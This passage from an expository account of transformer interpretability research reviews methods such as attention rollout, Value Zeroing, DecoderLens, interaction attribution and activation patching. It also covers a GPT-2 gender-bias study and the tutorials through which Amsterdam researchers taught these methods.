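Rollout did better than raw attention here too, but worse than the new method. They left out attention flow because it was too slow. Their method multiplies matrices across layers as rollout does, but most of its advantage comes from what goes into the matrices. When they used only the last layer, without the multiplication, it still classified 78.32 percent of pixels correctly.

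### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, criticised rollout for assuming without justification that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. Their alternative, Value Zeroing, measures a word's contribution by taking it away. The researcher runs a layer normally and saves its output, then sets one word's value vector to zero in every head and runs the layer again. The contribution of word j to position i is the cosine distance

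Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(xᵢ, xᵢ′),

where xᵢ is the normal output at position i and xᵢ′ is the output without the value vector of word j. The distance is zero if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it grows with the angle between them.

Suppose that BERT has to fill the gap in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", and that a layer's output at the gap is (3, 4). Real outputs have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. If zeroing "keys" changes the output to (0, 5), the cosine between the two outputs is 20/25, so the cosine distance is 0.2. If zeroing "cabinet" changes it to (4, 3), the distance is 0.04. In this invented example, the output at the gap depends five times as much on "keys" as on "cabinet".

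Value Zeroing leaves the attention weights unchanged, whereas deleting the word would alter them. It compares the outputs of the whole layer, so it also includes the effects of the residual connection and the feed-forward network. Unlike rollout, it is a causal intervention, but it measures the effect on a representation rather than on the model's final prediction.

The team tested Value Zeroing on 2,138 sentences in which a single cue word determines the right form of a hidden word. For example, the hidden word in "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne" must be "do" rather than "does" because "pictures" is plural. Value Zeroing gave the cue words a larger share of the total score than the other context-mixing methods did, while raw attention did worse than random numbers.

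The team also tested whether the cue's share of the score was higher, as it should be, in layers where a probe can more easily read singular or plural from the gap. For Value Zeroing, the correlation was 0.65 in the original BERT and 0.64 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.52 and 0.56 for Kobayashi's method. These results are less impressive than they sound because the probe's performance rises steadily through the layers, so any score that also tends to rise with depth would correlate well with it.

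The most direct test compares the scores with blank-out. With all layers combined, Value Zeroing had a correlation of 0.26 with the blank-out scores in the original BERT and 0.31 in the fine-tuned one. These were the highest correlations of any method, but they leave most of the differences between words unexplained. Kobayashi's method reached 0.19 and 0.14, and attention weights got −0.10 and −0.07. The team combined the layers using rollout, so the negative figures are in effect the results for attention rollout. Attention rollout had reached 0.71 in 2020 on a small model trained for a single task, but that success evidently did not carry over to BERT. Value Zeroing still depends on rollout's matrix multiplication to produce one score for the whole model.

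### From text to speech

In French, "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so a speech recogniser transcribing "Elle a perdu les livres" has to get the plural from "les". Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues used such homophones in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023), which won an award at EMNLP. They selected 1,000 recordings that all five of their models had transcribed correctly and in which a single cue word, such as an article or pronoun, determines the spelling. A spoken word covers about 19 positions in these models, so the researchers set all its value vectors to zero together.

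The models were of two types. In the XLSR models, an encoder turns the sound into hidden states and a final layer produces the transcript from them. Whisper also has a decoder, which generates the transcript one token at a time and can use both the encoded sound and the words it has already generated.

In the XLSR models, the cue contributed most to the ambiguous word in the middle layers, and probes became much better at telling singular from plural at about the same point. Whisper's encoder made little use of the cue except in a few late layers. Its decoder relied on the "les" it had just generated.

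The team tested this explanation without Value Zeroing. If it was right, silencing "les" in the recording should have little effect on Whisper as long as the written "les" was still there. As predicted, Whisper's confidence in the right spelling fell substantially only when they blanked out the written word, whereas the XLSR models lost confidence when the sound was missing.

The agreement between these tests makes this the most convincing application of Value Zeroing. The probes provide weaker evidence than the silencing test, at least for Whisper's decoder, where they were very accurate even when the model's weights were random. They had probably learned to recognise the words themselves, which is the problem control tasks expose. The study also covers only cases that had one cue and that the models got right, so it doesn't show what happens when cues conflict or when a model makes a mistake.

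*DecoderLens* (2023), by Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues including Zuidema and Jumelet, introduced a different way to look inside models like Whisper. Normally the decoder receives the output of the encoder's last layer. DecoderLens gives it the output of an earlier layer instead and has it generate text from that. For a recording about turning off "gadgets that are not in use", Whisper's decoder produced nothing from the first seven layers and "tornado" from the ninth. From layer 15 it produced almost the whole sentence, but with "not news" for "not in use", and from layer 21 it got that phrase right.

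The output is easy to read, but it depends on the decoder as well as the layer. The decoder never learned to use early layers, which may contain information in a form it can't decode. In a small model that the team trained to solve logic problems, the decoder also produced correctly formatted answers when its input was random noise.

### Choosing a method

The methods answer different questions, and their costs differ a great deal.

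| Question | Method | Cost beyond one normal run |
|---|---|---|
| Which words or image patches could have reached this position through attention? | Attention rollout | One matrix multiplication per layer |
| How much could have reached it if the weights are upper limits? | Attention flow | A maximum-flow calculation for each input word |
| Which words does this layer use to build a representation? | Value Zeroing | One extra run of the layer for each word |
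| What can the decoder already produce from this encoder layer? | DecoderLens | One extra run of the decoder for each layer |
| Does the prediction depend on this word? | Blank-out | One extra run of the model for each word |

Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation needed by four for rollout and by sixteen for flow, so flow is practical only for short inputs. Applying Value Zeroing to every layer for a 20-word sentence takes about as much computation as running the model 20 more times.

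Both Amsterdam papers used blank-out, a model-agnostic method, as the standard for evaluating their own methods. Blank-out is the obvious choice for finding out only whether a prediction depended on a word. The Transformer-specific methods are worth using to find where in the model the information was combined, and rollout is also worth using when there are too many inputs to test one by one.

### Who uses these methods

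Within months, rollout had an important use in image recognition. The Vision Transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them as if they were words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), who introduced the model in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, used rollout to map which parts of a picture it attends to. From these maps, they observed that it attends to regions relevant to the classification. The two groups had some contact, since Abnar and Zuidema thank Mostafa Dehghani, one of the Vision Transformer's developers, for feedback on their own paper.

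Several papers from 2026 also use rollout. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* uses it in training to adjust a vision Transformer so that its rollout map comes closer to human attention. This is a demanding use of the method, because training could improve the map without changing what the model relies on. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* uses rollout to test whether explanations work better when they stay close to the way a model routes information. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* develops the mathematics of rollout and derives new scores from it, with the warning that rollout does not follow the exact hidden states. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* builds on rollout but adds gradients to cover the nonlinear parts of the model.

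Other papers use rollout only as a baseline, which is evidence that it is well known but not that researchers trust it. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) compared four methods by removing image patches in order of importance, and rollout came last on all three datasets. It scored 0.27 on ImageNet, against 0.38 for the best method, and the gap was wider on the other two (0.15 against 0.46, and 0.18 against 0.44). *DEX-AR* (2026), on models that combine images and text, and *There is More to Attention* (2025) also use rollout for comparison.

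Rollout has a mixed reputation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it as one of two standard attribution methods for Transformers, while *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, says it has no theoretical justification. Both descriptions are fair. Rollout is simple, takes little compute, and is usually better than looking at a single layer, but newer methods have repeatedly outperformed it.

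Value Zeroing appears to have been adopted much less widely. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) applies it to BERT and GPT-2 on sentences with several cue words, which the earlier experiments left out.

DecoderLens has a practical use in speech recognition. *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) applies it to languages with little training data, including Javanese, which Whisper does not explicitly support. The reasoning is that Whisper's last encoder layers are too specialised in the languages it handles well, so an earlier layer may give a better transcript. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) calls essentially the same procedure "Encoder Lens", though the similarity alone doesn't establish that the idea came from Amsterdam.

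## Teaching the methods: the Amsterdam course and the 2024 tutorial

Zuidema and his colleagues have also taught interpretability methods, first to master's students in Amsterdam and then to researchers at international conferences.

### The master's course

According to the instructor biographies in *Transformer-specific Interpretability*, a tutorial by Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), Zuidema taught "Interpretability and Explainability in AI" in 2022 and 2023. The course is part of the University of Amsterdam's master's programme in artificial intelligence. Adrian Sauter, a student, lists it for spring 2024 on a *coursework* page, and Ana Lucic, an assistant professor at the university, lists it in her *CV* as a course she taught in 2025. So the course ran for at least four years, and Zuidema was not its only teacher. These lists don't include the course's readings or grading methods.

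They also contain little about what students did with the course. Sauter later interned at KPN, one of InDeep's partners, applying concept bottlenecks to transcripts of customer calls. InDeep hoped for this kind of exchange with industry, but a list of courses isn't enough to establish that this one led to the internship.

The clearest case of a student project that became a published paper is *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias in an English Language Model*, by Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023). Abhijith Chintam and Rahel Beloch were students in the master's programme, and van der Wal says the work began as a course project. It is unclear which course this was. The date fits the 2023 edition of Zuidema's course, but Jumelet helped teach several other courses on language and interpretability in the same programme, and Michael Hanna, a doctoral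 student at the ILLC, led a workshop there on the mechanisms inside networks.

Other ILLC staff now teach the subject. In 2025/26, Fausto Carcassi taught *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models*, a project course in which groups of students applied existing interpretability software to a model.

### The tutorial in Malta

Mohebbi, Jumelet, Hanna, Zuidema and Afra Alishahi of Tilburg gave the tutorial on 21 March 2024 at EACL, the European conference on computational linguistics. People who worked on other topics had often asked them which interpretability techniques to use, for example to monitor training or make a model smaller. The instructors wanted to reach these people as well as specialists. They expected participants to know the basics of Transformers and have some experience programming with them.

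The afternoon had three hours of teaching and discussion, as the schedule from Mohebbi and colleagues sets out.

| Time | Session | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Lecture | Model-agnostic methods, including probing and feature attribution, and their limits |
| 14:30 | Lecture | Context mixing, from raw attention to Value Zeroing |
| 15:00 | Notebook session | Measuring context mixing |
| 16:00 | Lecture | Circuits and causal interventions |
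| 16:30 | Notebook session | Finding mechanisms in a language model |
| 17:00 | Discussion | Open questions and what the field lacks |

In the notebook sessions, participants could run prepared code in a web browser while the presenters explained it.

Most of the research covered in the tutorial came from other laboratories, as the instructors had promised in their abstract, to give "an honest and broad overview". Zuidema is an author of three of the twelve papers their reading list recommends on measuring context mixing. The list for the circuits lecture includes one paper by Hanna and a series from Anthropic. The tutorial is therefore better evidence of the instructors' role as teachers of the field than of the importance of their own methods.

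### The case for Transformer-specific methods

The instructors, Mohebbi and colleagues, also called for "a transition from model-agnostic approaches to Transformer-specific methods", which follow the steps of the model's computation through its layers and attention heads. Model-agnostic methods work whatever the network's design. Feature attribution, for instance, scores each input word's contribution to a prediction, and researchers can calculate these scores for an LSTM or a Transformer. The instructors objected that model-agnostic methods often disagree with one another and become unreliable when researchers move them from one domain to another.

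Someone who needs an explanation has no obvious way to choose when one method attributes a prediction to "keys" and another attributes it to "cabinet". Sometimes both are right because they measure different things, such as the effect of deleting a word and the effect of changing its embedding slightly. Transformer-specific methods disagree too, as the context-mixing scores for BERT did, so disagreement is a reason to test every method, including those built for Transformers.

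### Testing attribution on known grammars

Jumelet and Zuidema had already developed such a test in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023), which became part of Jumelet's University of Amsterdam thesis. They studied interactions between words. In "not bad", for example, separate scores for each word can't show whether "not" mattered by itself or because it reversed the meaning of "bad". An interaction method scores the two words as a pair.

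Nobody knows for certain which pairs a large language model relies on, so Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks on artificial languages. The networks learned to tell correct strings from slightly corrupted ones with 100 percent accuracy on both training and test strings. Because a network that makes no mistakes has very probably learned the rule, the researchers knew which symbols had to interact and could check whether each method detected those interactions.

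The simplest method, Group Ablation, removes two symbols together and measures the change in the network's output v:

Γᵢⱼ = v(x) − v(x without i and j).

Two other methods, SII and STII, use ideas from game theory to compare the effect of the pair across every combination of the other symbols. Integrated Hessians uses second derivatives to measure how much the effect of one symbol depends on another.

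All of these methods except the plain derivative ones need a baseline, something to replace a removed symbol. The choice of baseline, which can be a list of zeros, a different symbol or a sample from the training data, turned out to be crucial.

In the first language, a string is correct if its first two symbols are the same, so "aabcb" is correct and "cabcb" is not. Jumelet and Zuidema ranked all the interactions and scored each method from 0 to 1, where 1 means the method always put the right pair first and about 0.5 is chance. A method's score could depend heavily on the baseline. Group Ablation scored 0.49 with zeros as the baseline but 1.00 with replacements from correct strings, while Archipelago scored 0.24 with replacements from correct strings and 1.00 with replacements from corrupted ones.

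The second language consists of nested brackets of two types, such as "([])", where each opening bracket must interact with its partner. For comparison, the researchers tested RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, after training it to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically, as "keys" depends on the verb in "The keys rattled".

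| Method | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other bracket type | Brackets: sampled | English: zeros | English: sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.702 | 0.491 |
| SII | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.746 | 0.696 |
| STII | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.952 | 0.741 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | not tested | 0.577 | not tested |

Replacing each bracket with one of the other type worked best on the artificial language, but English words have no obvious counterpart to swap in. Sampling from real text is a more general method. It clearly beat zeros on brackets but did worse than zeros on English, so the bracket results would have been a poor guide to choosing a baseline for RoBERTa.

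Jumelet and Zuidema call this the Attribution Generalisation problem, meaning that a method that works on a small, controlled task may not work on a large model. The English results are harder to interpret than the others because RoBERTa may not rely on these grammatical links. The match between the interactions and the grammar also correlated only weakly (0.14) with the model's judgement of a sentence. SII and STII also require a lot of computation. A sentence of 14 tokens, the longest in the study, has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations to consider, and each further token doubles the number.

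These results support the tutorial's warning about model-agnostic methods but not its call to move on from them. With a suitable baseline, three of the methods recovered the bracket rules almost perfectly. Transformer-specific methods don't always generalise either, since attention rollout did well on a small model but poorly on BERT. Model-agnostic methods also let researchers compare different network designs and provide an independent check, as the silencing test did for Value Zeroing in the study of French homophones. Researchers have good reason to use both kinds of method and to be suspicious when the results conflict.

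### Finding a circuit by activation patching

Hanna's part of the tutorial was about circuits, the small sets of connected components that together produce a behaviour. Researchers often look for them with activation patching, which means copying one component's output from one run of the model into another.

Suppose that the clean input is "The keys to the cabinet" and the corrupted input is "The key to the cabinet". The score is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", so a positive score means that the model prefers "are". In this invented example, the score is 4 on the clean input and −2 on the corrupted one. The researcher saves the output of every attention head during the clean run. Then they run the model on the corrupted input but replace the output of one head with the saved version. If the score rises to 1, the fraction restored is

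(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5.

The patch restores half the difference, which suggests that this head carries much of the information about whether the subject is plural. It also changes the model's prediction to "are", since a score of 1 favours that verb. The researcher repeats this for the other components, then tests a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it. If the circuit is right, the model should still predict the correct verb.

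Wiegreffe (2024), in *Explanation in the Era of LLMs*, points out that every patch needs a separate run and that testing components one at a time assumes they work independently. Two heads that matter only together could both look unimportant. Testing every combination is impossible even in GPT-2 small, whose 144 attention heads form more than 700 trillion possible sets of ten. The result also depends on the corrupted input. Changing "keys" to "key" can reveal how the model handles number, but not how it recognises the subject.

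### Locating gender bias in GPT-2

Chintam and colleagues, who included Zuidema, Hanna and van der Wal, used patching to investigate why GPT-2 small tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she" and "The doctor said that" with "he". They had 5,083 such sentences, built from 17 templates and 299 professions. For each one they made a second version that pushes the model towards the other pronoun, with "man" in place of "nurse" or "woman" in place of "doctor". They then copied the outputs of attention heads from the second version into the first and measured the change in the ratio

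P(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / P(stereotypical pronoun).

They searched for the responsible heads in three ways. Causal mediation analysis patches the heads one at a time, and the team kept the ten with the largest effects. Automated circuit discovery tests the connections between components and removes those the model doesn't need. The team's own method, DiffMask+, learns which heads to replace together while changing the model's other predictions as little as possible. Five heads appeared in all three results, and most of the heads were in the last four layers. An earlier study by Jesse Vig and colleagues, using mainly other test sentences, had found heads in the middle layers, so the location of "gender bias" probably depends on how researchers measure it.

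The team then trained GPT-2 further on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, changing only selected parts of the model. The table gives the percentage improvement over the original model, averaged over five training runs. Negative numbers mean the model got worse.

| Parts allowed to change | Text prediction | Grammar | CrowS-Pairs (bias) | WinoBias (bias) | Professions (bias) |
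|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −44.2 | −3.9 | −1.4 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Ten random heads | −17.0 | −3.0 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Last four attention layers | −12.6 | −3.4 | −0.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Ten heads from causal mediation | −16.6 | −3.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | −17.5 | −2.4 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

Locating the heads helped most on CrowS-Pairs, which compares more and less stereotypical versions of a sentence. The original model preferred the stereotypical version 58 percent of the time. Retraining the DiffMask+ heads lowered this to 55 percent, where 50 percent would mean no overall preference. Retraining random heads brought no improvement on this test. On the other two bias tests, retraining the last four attention layers worked better than retraining the ten DiffMask+ heads, and it harmed text prediction less.

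The targeted changes caused a 17 percent loss in text prediction, which is substantial and about the same as the loss from changing ten random heads. The team calls the loss of language quality minimal, but that is true only in comparison with retraining the whole model. The University of Amsterdam was also generous when it announced van der Wal's defence in 2026, reporting that bias fell while the model's quality largely remained intact. The study is better evidence that researchers can find components involved in a bias than that they can remove the bias without much loss of language quality. In his thesis, van der Wal extends the experiments to two Dutch versions of GPT-2.

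### How the teaching spread

Later in 2024, Wiegreffe drew on the Malta tutorial when she taught part of a tutorial at NAACL, the North American counterpart of EACL. Her slides link to the Malta website, slides and recording, and she credits Hanna for a slide on circuits. She also cites *Under the Hood* as an example of using interventions to make probing causal. The slides don't record how many people attended her tutorial or whether they later used the methods.

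In December 2024, the five instructors and Sandro Pezzelle, another ILLC researcher, released six short videos for a wider audience. According to ILLC's *Tools and Tutorials*, the series starts with why interpretability matters, then covers context mixing and circuits.

A tutorial on speech, *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models*, followed at the Interspeech conference in Rotterdam on 17 August 2025. Zuidema was one of eight contributors, but colleagues, including his doctoral students Pouw and de Heer Kloots, gave the lectures and demonstrations. The tutorial begins with probing and ways to compare the hidden states of different models. The second half covers context mixing and feature attribution, and the materials include DecoderLens and Value Zeroing.

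This tutorial gave model-agnostic methods a much larger place than the call in Malta for a "transition" would suggest. A newer tutorial by Zuidema and Lucic does the same, covering feature attribution alongside circuits. It also includes networks other than Transformers, with applications such as weather and molecular simulation. InDeep members also continued to build attribution software, including Inseq, a library for calculating attribution scores for models that generate text, whose development Sarti led. ILLC reports over 25,000 downloads of Inseq, though one person may download it many times.

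The instructors also helped run the BlackboxNLP workshop. Alishahi was one of its founders, and Jumelet and Mohebbi co-organised it in 2023 and 2024, so its acceptance of papers from the Amsterdam network is not an entirely independent judgement. The gender-bias study, for example, appeared at the 2023 workshop, whose proceedings Jumelet and Mohebbi co-edited.

### Hanna's work on circuits

Hanna names Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov, not Zuidema, as his doctoral supervisors. Belinkov wrote the survey *Probing Classifiers*. ELLIS, the European research network that arranged the doctorate, gives its planned dates as September 2022 to August 2026 on the page *Interpreting NLP models through the lens of cognition and linguistics*. Pezzelle's Mulini Lab lists Hanna as a core member and includes his circuit research among its own. Zuidema worked with Hanna on the gender-bias study and the tutorial,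 but these records don't support crediting Zuidema with Hanna's later methods.

Hanna also learned from people outside Amsterdam. In January 2023 he took part in a research programme at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in California. Later that year, he, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien published a study of the circuit GPT-2 uses to determine whether one number is greater than another. He then worked on making circuit-finding more accurate and practical for larger models. As Hanna writes in *Fellowship Proposal*, his software became the basis for the circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits.

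An ordinary circuit shows which components matter but not what they represent, and one attention head may do several jobs. Hanna therefore turned to feature circuits, which use separately trained models to break hidden states into features that ideally each stand for one concept. His example is "After the politician signed the bill", which could continue with a comma or with "was". One set of grammatical features leads the model to treat "bill" as the object of "signed" and predict a comma, while another leads it to treat "bill" as the subject of a new clause and predict "was".

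In May 2025, Hanna, then a research fellow at Anthropic, and Mateusz Piotrowski released circuit-tracer, a library for finding such circuits in open models. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey supervised the project. People can also use it on the website Neuronpedia, which produces a circuit in a few seconds. Checking whether a circuit is correct is harder. Hanna notes that the usual test, disabling everything outside the circuit, works poorly for feature circuits because they leave out so much of the model, and that researchers still lack a standard alternative.
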